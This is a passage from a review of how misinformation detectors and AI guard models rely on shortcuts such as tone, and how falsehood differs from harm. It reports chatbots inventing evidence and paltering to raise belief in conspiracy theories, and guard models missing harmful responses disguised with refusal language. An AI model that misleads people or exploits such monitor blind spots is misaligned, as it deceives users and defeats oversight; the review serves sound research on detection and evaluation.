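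DeBERTa's accuracy fell on 13 of the 16 datasets, and on six of them by more than half. It rose slightly on GossipCop. On RumourEval, the comparison copy scored zero, so accuracy could not fall any lower. On kaggle2, a collection of news articles, it stayed at 100 per cent. Wan's team also reversed the links with writing style, topic and how predictable the wording was, and none of these reversals lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on kaggle2 by more than one or two points. Some other cue must separate that dataset's true and false articles very well. It could be as trivial as a news agency's house style, which identifies the true articles in ISOT.

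### Writing the tone into the texts

Sorting existing texts leaves few to work with, so Wan and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 write a positive and a negative version of each text, keeping the content the same. For a post about a shark on a Houston freeway, one version used the phrase "fin-tastic surprise" and the other "absolutely disgusting". With every text in both tones, the researchers could test both pairings of tone and truth. They averaged the results over all 16 datasets.

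| Detector | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with tone reversed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| CATCH, designed to ignore misleading cues | 78.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, prompted without training | 58.8% | 52.6% |
| Mistral, prompted without training | 53.9% | 51.9% |

Rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Llama 3 also rewrote the texts as if their author were young or old, and human judges could not tell the two versions apart. BERT's accuracy on these texts, under the same reversed design, was still 73.4 per cent.

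Accuracy far below 50 per cent means something different from ignorance. On a test with equal numbers of true and false texts, a detector that knows nothing is right about half the time. One that is right 9.1 per cent of the time has found a pattern and is applying it consistently in the wrong direction: swap its answers and it would be right 90.9 per cent of the time. A rough model gives an idea of how far BERT relied on tone. Suppose it follows tone on a share s of the texts, where it is always wrong, and is right at its usual rate on the rest. Then

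(1 − s) × 78.1 = 9.1

and s is 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.76 for DeBERTa.

The researchers confirmed this interpretation by testing DeBERTa on two standard sentiment tasks, which involve telling positive sentences from negative ones. Training on misinformation labels tied to tone raised its accuracy on these tasks by up to 26.7 per cent, although the training included no sentiment labels. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this was convergent evidence that the falsehood detector was measuring the wrong construct, sentiment. Sentiment can similarly confound probes that look for lies inside a language model.

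The model's reliance on sentiment also grew during training. On AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, DeBERTa's test accuracy fell as training continued. When Wan's team instead filled the training set with texts in which tone and truth were linked in the same way as in the test set, accuracy approached 100 per cent, above the 93 per cent that DeBERTa normally reaches on that dataset. A developer who saw only that result would think the model was excellent at detecting falsehood.

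### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

Detectors trained on ordinary news articles rely on tone as well. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed only the test articles. They told a language model to rewrite the true ones with negative sentiment and the false ones with positive sentiment, without changing any facts.

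RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore publishers' writing style, lost 11.5 and 6.4 points. Llama 3.1, which the researchers prompted but did not train on these datasets, lost 4.9 and 4.0 points.

They had expected detectors to treat negative articles as false and positive ones as true, so they gave Llama 3.1 positive, negative and neutral versions of every test article. It had caught 22 of the 45 false PolitiFact articles in their original form. Neutral rewriting changed 10 of those 22 verdicts to "real", compared with 4 for positive rewriting and 2 for negative. The neutral versions were therefore the hardest to catch, rather than the positive ones as expected.

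Adding up all the changes in verdict gives the share of articles that Llama 3.1 called real, whether true or false:

| Version of the articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 73% |
| Neutral | 77% | 77% |
| Positive | 58% | 47% |
| Negative | 52% | 41% |

Half the articles in each set are true, so a perfect detector would have 50 per cent in every row. Llama 3.1 labels neutral articles as real more often than strongly positive or negative ones. "Neutral means real" describes this pattern much better than "negative means fake". It also fits the PolitiFact counts above, in which neutral items were most often true. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that news agencies try to report neutrally while fake news uses emotion to persuade. If so, fake news written in a news agency's neutral style could easily get past the detector.

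The rule doesn't hold for every detector. Given the neutral versions of the GossipCop articles, SheepDog flagged 96 per cent of the false ones but also 93 per cent of the true ones. It may have reacted to some trace of the machine rewriting. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which GPT-4o rewrote the same test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. SheepDog's accuracy on GossipCop stayed between 74.7 and 76.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent on the originals. On PolitiFact, it fell from 88.8 per cent to 84.2 per cent on the angry versions and 71.7 per cent on the happy ones.

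Part of the difference between the two experiments comes from their design. Guo's team gave every article in a test the same emotion, which removes tone as a clue. Tahmasebi's first test gave true and false articles opposite tones, which makes tone misleading. The second design is harder on a detector that uses tone along with other clues. It is also closer to what a deliberate deceiver would do to the false articles, though nobody has an obvious reason to rewrite the true ones as negative.

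### How far the results carry over

In the *Truth over Tricks* experiments, the researchers made tone match truth perfectly in the training data. The original Pheme posts have almost no such link. Of the negative posts, 151 are false and 144 are true, and a rule that flagged negative posts and passed positive ones would be right 55 per cent of the time. Training on the original posts would therefore do little to make a detector rely on tone. The fall to 31.0 per cent shows what DeBERTa can learn, but it is weak evidence of what detectors in use have learned. RoBERTa's fall after ordinary training is better evidence of that, although it comes from research datasets rather than a platform's own system.

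The test sets are small. The 89.7 and 31.0 per cent on Pheme are 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29, and each is the best of five runs. Some results are hard to explain. On the FakeNews dataset, BERT got none of the 16 test texts right after random training and nine right after training with the reversed link. The averages from the rewritten texts are much more reliable, because most of those test sets have 200 texts. PolitiFact, where Tahmasebi's and Guo's teams found their largest falls, has 90 test articles, so each article changes accuracy by 1.1 points.

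Some rewrites also changed facts. An expert compared 30 of Tahmasebi's rewritten articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. This affects the first test, which used negative versions of true articles. If three in ten of them misquote someone, a detector could correctly flag those articles as false and be scored as wrong. RoBERTa can't look up quotations, so it probably didn't detect the changes. The neutral versions appear more reliable, though finding no errors in ten articles is still compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter.

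Wan and colleagues go too far in taking the prompted language models' steady accuracy as a sign that the models capture deeper meaning. Llama 3 and Mistral were not trained on the texts in which tone went with truth, so reversing that link couldn't mislead them. Their accuracy also had little room to fall, since it started at 58.8 and 53.9 per cent. Tahmasebi's team examined Llama 3.1's verdicts one by one and found that they did shift with tone.

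*MANTIS* (2026) finds the opposite, with prompted models losing more than trained detectors. It tested seven prompted models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on articles rewritten to change their style, emotion or framing. For the trained detector SheepDog on GossipCop, only 8.6 per cent of initially correct verdicts changed under at least one rewrite. This is far milder than the collapse in *Truth over Tricks*, and probably closer to what happens when the training data don't force a link between sentiment and falsehood.

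### When a machine writes the falsehood

Even a real link between tone and falsehood may not last, because a language model can write in any tone its user asks for. AIhub reports on experiments in which GPT presented the same information as a plain news story and as a sympathetic social media post. In that research, the detector CT-BERT missed 27 of 500 pieces of AI-written misinformation and two of the human-written ones. Zhou, a researcher on the project, attributes the difference to language, including tone, sentiment and a shortage of the usual keywords.

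By default, AI-written falsehoods can be quite negative. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), which used news about South Africa, the true articles had an average sentiment score of 16.68 and the AI-written fakes −2.72. Readers didn't use this difference to spot the fakes, which they rated slightly more credible than the true articles (3.37 out of 5 against 3.27). Some deceivers will also want to add emotion. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes research in which prompts for fear, anger or urgency made generated misinformation more persuasive.

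A deceiver therefore has to choose between stirring readers' emotions and sounding like a news agency, and a detector that relies on tone catches only those who write emotionally.

Vagueness may be a more lasting sign of falsehood. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), researchers asked two language models for ordinary text and for misinformation on the same five topics. The misinformation contained phrases such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months" between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph, and the ordinary text contained none. Vague wording is at least related to truth, since it makes a claim harder to check, but it is still a surface cue. Honest reporters write "local officials" when a source won't be named, and a deceiver can ask the model for exact dates and invented names.

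### Neutralising the tone

If tone misleads a detector, builders can try to remove tone from the articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues had a language model rewrite every training article in a neutral tone, then trained Llama 3.1 on the rewritten versions. Their system, AdSent, neutralises each new article in the same way before classifying it.

On neutralised PolitiFact articles, AdSent reached a macro-F1 of 87.8 and SheepDog 83.0. On GossipCop the scores were 78.3 and 39.6. The comparison favours AdSent, because only AdSent had trained on neutralised text. A fairer comparison is with SheepDog's score on the original PolitiFact articles, 89.9, about two points above AdSent's on the neutralised ones. Evidently, a detector can do nearly as well on PolitiFact when the articles have very little tone.

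Neutralising works less well once a detector has learned to rely on tone. Wan's team applied it to training and test texts with the reversed link between tone and falsehood, and BERT's accuracy rose from 9.1 to 34.9 per cent, still worse than guessing. Summarising the facts without sentiment instead raised it to 40.0 per cent. Neutralised texts still differ in wording, and a detector can learn those differences as easily as the original difference in tone. For example, after neutralisation, the cheerful version of the shark story said that a photo was "generating interest", while the disgusted version said that a report had "surfaced".

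Combining the two methods helped more in the one case the team reported. On AntiVax, DeBERTa scored 44.8 per cent with neutral rewriting alone and 69.2 per cent with rewriting followed by summarising, compared with 93 per cent under ordinary conditions. When the texts had no strong cue to remove, as with the imitated ages, rewriting usually lowered the score by a point or two, perhaps because it sometimes altered the facts.

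The rewriter may also remove something that matters. If a politician called a policy "a disgrace" and the rewriter reports that the politician "expressed concern", the rewritten article is less accurate than the original. Ten articles without errors are encouraging, but they are a small sample for a platform that would rewrite millions.

### What is left once the tone is gone

A text without tone still has a topic, a style, names, and signs of where it came from. *MANTIS* gives an idea of how much these matter. It rewrote GossipCop articles in three separate ways, changing the emotion, the writing style, or the framing (from public information to a post that seeks engagement, or the reverse). It then counted the correct Llama 3.1 verdicts that only one of the changes overturned. Emotion alone overturned 42, style alone 41, and framing alone 82, so removing emotion would have dealt with the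 smaller part of the problem. Altered facts explain few of these failures, since two annotators checked 60 of the rewrites and agreed that 58 had kept their claims.

Wan and colleagues studied statements with almost none of these cues. They turned questions and answers from two existing collections into plain statements, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." They made the false versions by substituting a plausible wrong answer, so the true and false statements have the same form and tone and differ only in a fact.

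| Detector | First set of statements | Second set | AntiVax, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.5% | 54.5% | 90.5% |
| DeBERTa | 66.0% | 61.5% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 56.0% | 53.0% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. To do much better, a detector that reads only the text needs facts its language model has already learned. BERT and DeBERTa hold few of these in a usable form, and training examples about other questions can't supply the rest. Llama 3, at 8 billion parameters, is also small and dates from 2024. A larger model stores more facts and should do better, but it can't have stored facts about events that happened after its training.

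### Fact-checkers that skip the claim

The other way to reach the facts is to look them up, as automatic fact-checkers do by searching the web for a claim and reading the results. This should make tone irrelevant. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) examined whether such programs use the evidence at all when they judge a claim.

The researchers took claims that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated, and sorted the ratings into true, false and mixed. They trained and tested a BERT-based model on each claim with its top ten Google News search results, then did the same with the search results alone. On the Snopes claims, the model's macro-F1 was 0.295 with the claim and 0.298 without it. On the PolitiFact claims, it was 0.282 with the claim and 0.320 without it.

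A program can't check a claim it wasn't given, so it must have been judging the search results by some other quality. Kelk's team uses the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear to illustrate the danger. The search returns respectable articles about bears, and a program that measures only how respectable they sound has no basis for flagging the claim.

The researchers suspected emotion and style, so they tried to strip both from the texts. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives raised the Snopes score to 0.340, and including the claim now added 0.046. Making formal text informal had a smaller effect in the same direction. On PolitiFact, no treatment made the claim useful, though one combination of treatments reduced the loss from including it to 0.003.

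This supports the role of tone less strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adjectives carry much of a text's emotion, and the most successful treatment kept them. A version given extra information about the emotions in the search results scored highest on both sets of claims, so emotion helped it predict the ratings, but on the Snopes claims it also relied more on the claim than the original program did. All of these scores are close to what guessing among the three possible ratings would give. The firmer result is that adding the claim to the evidence did not improve the original program. Builders can check any fact-checker for this problem by removing or swapping the claim and seeing whether the verdicts change.

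## When falsehood is itself a proxy for harm

Even a detector that flagged all false statements and nothing else would be a proxy if a platform used it to prevent harm, because true statements can also lead people into harmful decisions. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how much this mattered for COVID-19 vaccines in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*.

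### 13,206 vaccine links

Allen's team defined a link's impact as the combination of how many people see it and how much it persuades those who do. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two online experiments they ran to measure persuasion, with 18,725 Americans in all. Participants said how willing they were to get a COVID-19 vaccine, looked at one item, and answered again.

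In the first experiment, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The drop did not differ significantly by age, gender, political party or earlier intentions, but it varied a lot from item to item, even though all 40 were false.

The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about vaccines on 10,122 people. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and how strongly it suggested that the vaccine would harm or help a person's health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one made no significant difference.

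The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021. They weighted each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link, and averaged the result over about 233 million US users. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the totals:

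| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged but sceptical of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect per view | Stronger | Weaker |
| Change in vaccination intentions per user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), it received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

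The totals are consistent with the experiments. A drop of 0.05 points for each of 233 million users, divided by 8.7 million views, is about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the first experiment. At 1.3 points per view, unflagged content would have needed about 400 million views to lower intentions by 2.28 points. Its effect per view was weaker, so it must have had more views than that.

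A detector that perfectly reproduced the fact-checkers' flags would have prevented about 2 per cent of the estimated drop if the platform had removed every flagged link. A perfect falsehood detector would prevent more, because fact-checkers can't review everything, but it would still let the *Tribune* story through.

### Why the flagged links were stronger per view

False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones. But when the researchers predicted each headline's effect from both its falsity and how harmful it made the vaccine sound, only the perceived harm remained a significant predictor. False headlines probably had a larger effect because they tend to be more alarming. Someone who invents a story about microchips in vaccines can make them sound more dangerous than a reporter who keeps to the facts.

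Falsity therefore seems to have predicted the damage because it often occurred alongside the property that mattered, much as negative tone predicts falsity in some datasets. However, the study had only 130 headlines, which is not many for separating two properties that often occur together, so falsity may have a small effect of its own that the researchers could not detect.

### What the estimate leaves out

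Allen's team measured intentions to get vaccinated, which people don't always act on. The team estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content, a figure Allen calls "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A 2.3-point drop in intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the team appears to have assumed that a little over half of them would have been vaccinated.

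A model also predicted the effects of nearly all the links, based on experiments with 130 headlines. Survey participants probably read a headline more attentively than people scrolling through Facebook, which would make the estimate too high. But the data cover only links, not videos, photos or text posts, so the researchers consider their total a lower bound. The total also comes from one platform in one country over three months.

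Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, which partly explains why they received only 8.7 million views. Without this moderation, false links might have spread much further, so the small effect of flagged links doesn't show that fact-checking was pointless.

A drop in vaccination intention is also a proxy for harm. A true report of a rare side effect could help someone at unusual risk make a better decision, but the method would count that person's change of mind as harm. Most lost vaccinations probably were harmful in early 2021, when the virus was killing thousands of Americans a day. The same assumption would be less safe for a treatment whose risks and benefits are more closely balanced.

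### The argument from falsehood to harm

These results support a general argument about detectors:

1. Content moderation aims to prevent harm.
2. Falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.
3. A detector can therefore be accurate about falsehood and inaccurate about harm, so its builders need to validate its score against harm separately.

Falsehood is a proxy for harm when a platform justifies removing posts by the damage they do. Encyclopedia editors, by contrast, want to remove a wrong date even if it would never hurt anyone. Their target is falsehood itself, so evidence that a detector finds it is enough.

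The *Tribune* headline shows that falsehood isn't necessary for harm, though it arguably implied something false, that the vaccine killed the doctor. AAAS's *Studied on social media* describes the framing as falsely implying causation because there was no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. A detector that checked implied claims would have had to identify one the text doesn't state and recognise that evidence for it was missing. The authorities were still investigating the death when the story spread.

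Missing context can mislead in the same way. Allen says the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them cast for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

A statement can be false without being harmful. If a post says the measles vaccine came out in 1964 instead of 1963, a perfect falsehood detector would flag it, but correcting the date wouldn't make anyone safer.

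With dangerous instructions, the relationship between falsehood and harm can reverse. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is more dangerous than one with an error that makes it fail, yet a falsehood detector would flag the flawed recipe and pass the correct one. A deception detector would miss the correct recipe too. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by language models, tells its graders not to count openly harmful help as deceptive unless the model also tries to mislead someone. That definition is sensible, but a company using the resulting scores to measure safety would need another detector for such recipes.

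Falsehood can still be a useful proxy for harm, just as smoke alarms save lives even though smoke is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dangerous fire. How well it works depends on the kind of harm, so it needs to be validated. By Messick's rule about harmful consequences, passing the *Tribune* story counts against a score if the platform interprets it as harmfulness, but not if the platform interprets it as falsehood, because the score leaves out part of the harmfulness construct.

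### True statements from AI systems

Language models can mislead with true statements too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

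When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory, participants' belief rose by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims that the program rated as clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, but belief still rose by 4.55 points.

Part of that improvement came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often ending up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its original effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by emphasising suspicious facts and omitting the context that explains them. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth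 of the conclusion. A detector that checks claims one at a time measures only local truth.

The remaining false claims could explain some of the effect. But belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. The accuracy ratings came from another language model with web access, so they contain some errors.

A further experiment compared four models that were current in early 2026. The researchers told each of them to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence:

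| Model | Share of claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and a count of false claims correctly identifies it as the safest model. Among the other three, the model with the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most. The margins of error overlap, so that order may be due to chance, but these three models show no sign that a higher share of false claims did more harm.

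Training a model to please users can make its true but misleading statements more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants, built on two small Llama models, in a simulated marketplace where the assistants had product information that shoppers couldn't see. The study estimated how much worse a shopper's choice turned out when an answer contained a particular kind of misleading language. Before the training, paltering (misleading someone with true statements) lowered the value of the choice by 0.49 on the study's scale, and claims without evidence lowered it by 0.58. After the training, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and claims without evidence by 0.53. Paltering had become the most harmful kind of answer, and a falsehood detector would have missed it.

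Larger models advising people about real purchases might behave differently. Deciding what counts as paltering is also hard. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label misleading language, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the kind. The researchers relied on a language model's labels, which matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

### Who decides what counts as harm

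Such low agreement supports an objection to making harm the target. A platform that may remove only false claims has to show that a claim is false, and the author can reply with evidence. Removing claims for being harmful only requires predicting bad consequences, and people disagree about which consequences are bad. This gives the classifier's owner more power over what others can say. A government, for example, could call criticism harmful because it reduces public trust.

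Some researchers limit their definitions to falsehood for clarity. Shu and Liu define fake news as "intentionally and verifiably false". *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, looks only for statements that a model believes to be false. It leaves out deceptive intent and true but misleading statements to avoid some of the conceptual problems of measuring deception.

The philosopher Adrian Yee argues in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science* that falsehood is not a neutral standard, because judgements of misinformation always depend on values. Someone who says that COVID-19 vaccines are "ineffective" may be giving great weight to a rare side effect, and a photograph can mislead without being true or false. Yee also cites a survey of 4,407 people in four countries, in which 69 per cent understood misinformation as information intentionally designed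 to mislead, and nearly half as information that gives an incomplete picture.

Developers of misinformation detectors usually let journalists, researchers or paid online workers decide what to label as misinformation. Yee wants the labellers to represent everyone the detector affects, and wants those people to consent to it as far as possible. Yee also wants the detector's results to fit those people's values and the best available theories of misinformation. One option is to require majority approval within each affected group. Another is to give more weight to groups in greater danger, such as the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar against whom people incited violence on Facebook. A third is to assign the weights at random.

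On this view, a detector that labels astronomy as misinformation could be valid in an isolated community where everyone believes in astrology, even if it suppressed a warning about an approaching asteroid. Yee accepts this awkward consequence, but rejects as invalid an imagined detector from the 1700s that flags doubts about bloodletting, because doctors trained it without consulting the patients who suffered from the treatment.

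Agreement is a poor test of factual claims, since the asteroid would hit the astrologers whatever they agreed on. It is a better way to settle questions of value, such as how many delayed vaccinations would justify limiting the reach of a true story. Evidence can help estimate the number of delayed vaccinations, but it can't settle how much they matter compared with free expression. Allen's team calls weighing the two "an extremely challenging normative question". Yee's procedure is much better suited to that question than to whether vaccines work.

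Restricting a classifier to falsehood doesn't remove its owner's discretion either, because someone still chooses which claims to check and what to do about them. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, cite a report that Facebook loosened its standards after conservatives complained of bias, and that it left some content up without labels that it would previously have flagged. Yee gives the example of Singapore, where the government defines misinformation partly by whether the information could be used to challenge the government.

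The objection is strongest against deleting true statements. A platform could answer much of it by deleting only claims it can show to be false, and using estimates of harm to decide which claims to check first. It would then check a false cancer cure with a million views before a wrong date. It could use milder measures for posts that are true but misleading. Allen recommends reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers and adding notes written by users. Rand asks editors to consider whether a headline is likely to mislead readers. Neither proposal would let a classifier remove the *Tribune* story.

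### What published detectors are built to do

Most published detectors fall further short of a platform's needs than a perfect falsehood detector would. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 well-cited papers on detecting misinformation. Every method they reviewed for classifying whole news articles relied on proxies such as writing style, sentiment or topic. About 70 per cent of the papers that reported performance claimed more than 80 per cent accuracy on at least one task. Fewer than 10 per cent of the methods had been tested on current data, and fewer than 5 per cent in real time.

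A platform has to act while a story is spreading, often before anyone has established the facts. Some methods flag a story only after it has spread in a suspicious pattern, and by then many people have seen it. Others need a list of known false stories or troll accounts, which human investigators have to compile first.

Xiao and Mayer also repeated three studies. One had trained a neural network to recognise fake news, and they reproduced its accuracy of 99.5 per cent on the original data. They then collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*, and made half of each set false by changing names, numbers and verbs. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The paper's more detailed error rates are hard to trust. It reports that the network flagged all 50 unedited Reuters articles as fake, although it had passed 73 of the 100 before any were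 edited.

The second study looked for troll accounts on Reddit using their contact with known trolls. Only one of its six measures, the number of comments an account made on posts where trolls had also commented, was consistently more than 60 per cent accurate by itself. An ordinary user who joins a popular discussion could also score highly on that measure. The third study rated the reliability and political leaning of whole websites from their text, web traffic and other data. On 11 of 12 test sets, the text alone did about as well as all the data together, so the system was mostly another text classifier.

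Xiao and Mayer recommend more work on tools that bring urgent cases to human moderators. They also point out that suggestion, insinuation and leading questions can mislead readers indirectly. Detecting them was not an explicit goal of any of the 248 papers.

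## What guard models and output filters respond to

Guard models, which check what users ask a language model and what it answers, are usually language models themselves. Like misinformation detectors, they are trained on labels that stand in for a harm, and they can learn shortcuts.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model receives a written policy and the text to check. The policy lists categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and often says how serious a text has to be before it counts as unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write the verdict on a prompt x under a policy s as

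verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here h(x) is the category and severity the model assigns to the prompt, and g applies the policy to them. Under the standard policy, a neutral statement that women have historically faced discrimination falls under violence and hate but has low severity, so the correct verdict is "safe".

A guard model can misinterpret the text, or interpret it correctly but fail to apply the policy. It can also do both correctly under a policy that doesn't cover the harm. The usual test, agreement with labelled examples, does not distinguish between these faults.

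### Toxicity scores

Before guard models became common, platforms and AI developers relied on toxicity classifiers, which score how rude or hateful a text is. The best known is the Perspective API, a free service from Google.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how toxicity classifiers learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity. In the training data, taken from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in about 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. The classifier therefore gave high scores to harmless sentences containing the word. Adding harmless texts with such words to the training data reduced the bias.

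Extra examples help less when the labels are biased. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. The human labellers had often misjudged the dialect. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

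Developers also used toxicity scores to make language models more polite. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the scores substantially, but human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained, partly because truly toxic outputs had become rare. The treated models also became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

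Google has announced that the Perspective API will close after 2026. Guard models now serve many of the purposes toxicity scores once did, and their written policies cover many kinds of harmful content that are not rude.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A guard can react to alarming words much as the older classifiers reacted to identity words. XSTest, a widely used test set, contains harmless prompts with words such as "kill", which can mean stopping a computer program. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of these prompts, although it had not been trained on XSTest.

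That good result covers only harmless prompts with alarming words, and the low false alarm rate may not carry over to other harmless prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), one classifier read a model's internal activations and had its threshold set on harmless prompts with alarming words. It flagged at least 59 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled attempts to trick a model, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent of them.

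### Refusal language as a sign of safety

A refusal of a harmful request is usually harmless. But a response can contain both refusal language and harmful content, and a guard model trained on few such responses may classify them as harmless because of the refusal language.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) audits two datasets used to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This pattern fits how developers often build such datasets. They take harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training.

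The researchers then added refusal language to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They counted a response as lost if any of three phrases reversed a correct verdict. The three guards trained on the audited datasets lost between 16 and 38 per cent of all harmful responses, compared with 1 to 6 per cent when the added sentences contained no refusal. The worst-affected guard had recognised only 67 per cent of the harmful responses to begin with, so it lost more than half of those it had caught.

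Two other guards were trained on data derived from Aegis2. Its builders had added 5,200 safe responses in more varied styles, such as explaining a danger or offering different help. Refusal language affected these guards only slightly more than the control sentences did. This fits well with the training data having made the difference, but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differed in other ways.

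Feng and colleagues also found a repair that doesn't require full retraining. They switched off the internal components most associated with the shortcut, which made up between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the total, depending on the guard. Across seven guards, the average loss fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent. The average F1 on unaltered responses barely changed, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals.

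Another way to investigate a guard is to have it quote the passage that justifies its verdict. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards this way on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The guard that quoted best reached F1 scores of 84 to 88 per cent for its verdicts, but the words it quoted overlapped with the reference passages by less than 15 per cent.

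This is weak evidence that the verdicts depend on the wrong features. Language models chose most of the reference passages, a harmful text may contain several passages that would justify the same verdict, and a guard may classify well without being good at quoting. Most guards' verdicts were least accurate on reasoning. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored 67 per cent on prompts and 51 per cent on reasoning.

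### Whether the written policy matters

If a guard model's verdicts depend on its policy, changing the policy should change the verdicts. Alloula's team tested 13 language models as safety judges, including three built specifically for safety. Removing the policy changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. That could be harmless, because the policy resembled the rules the models had probably learned in training.

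The researchers therefore altered the policy. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a listed harm was unsafe. The judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages, although following the new policies would have required them to change more than 15 per cent.

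The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. Under a policy that declared only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified every example correctly. They also did better, changing their verdicts more than twice as often, when the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2. They could evidently apply the altered policies, but when the task was about safety, their verdicts stayed closer to what they had learned in training.

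New facts were easier to introduce than altered policies. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06 on 194 English prompts that mentioned recent slang or events. In the formula above, the explanation improves the reading h(x), whereas the altered policies required a change in g.

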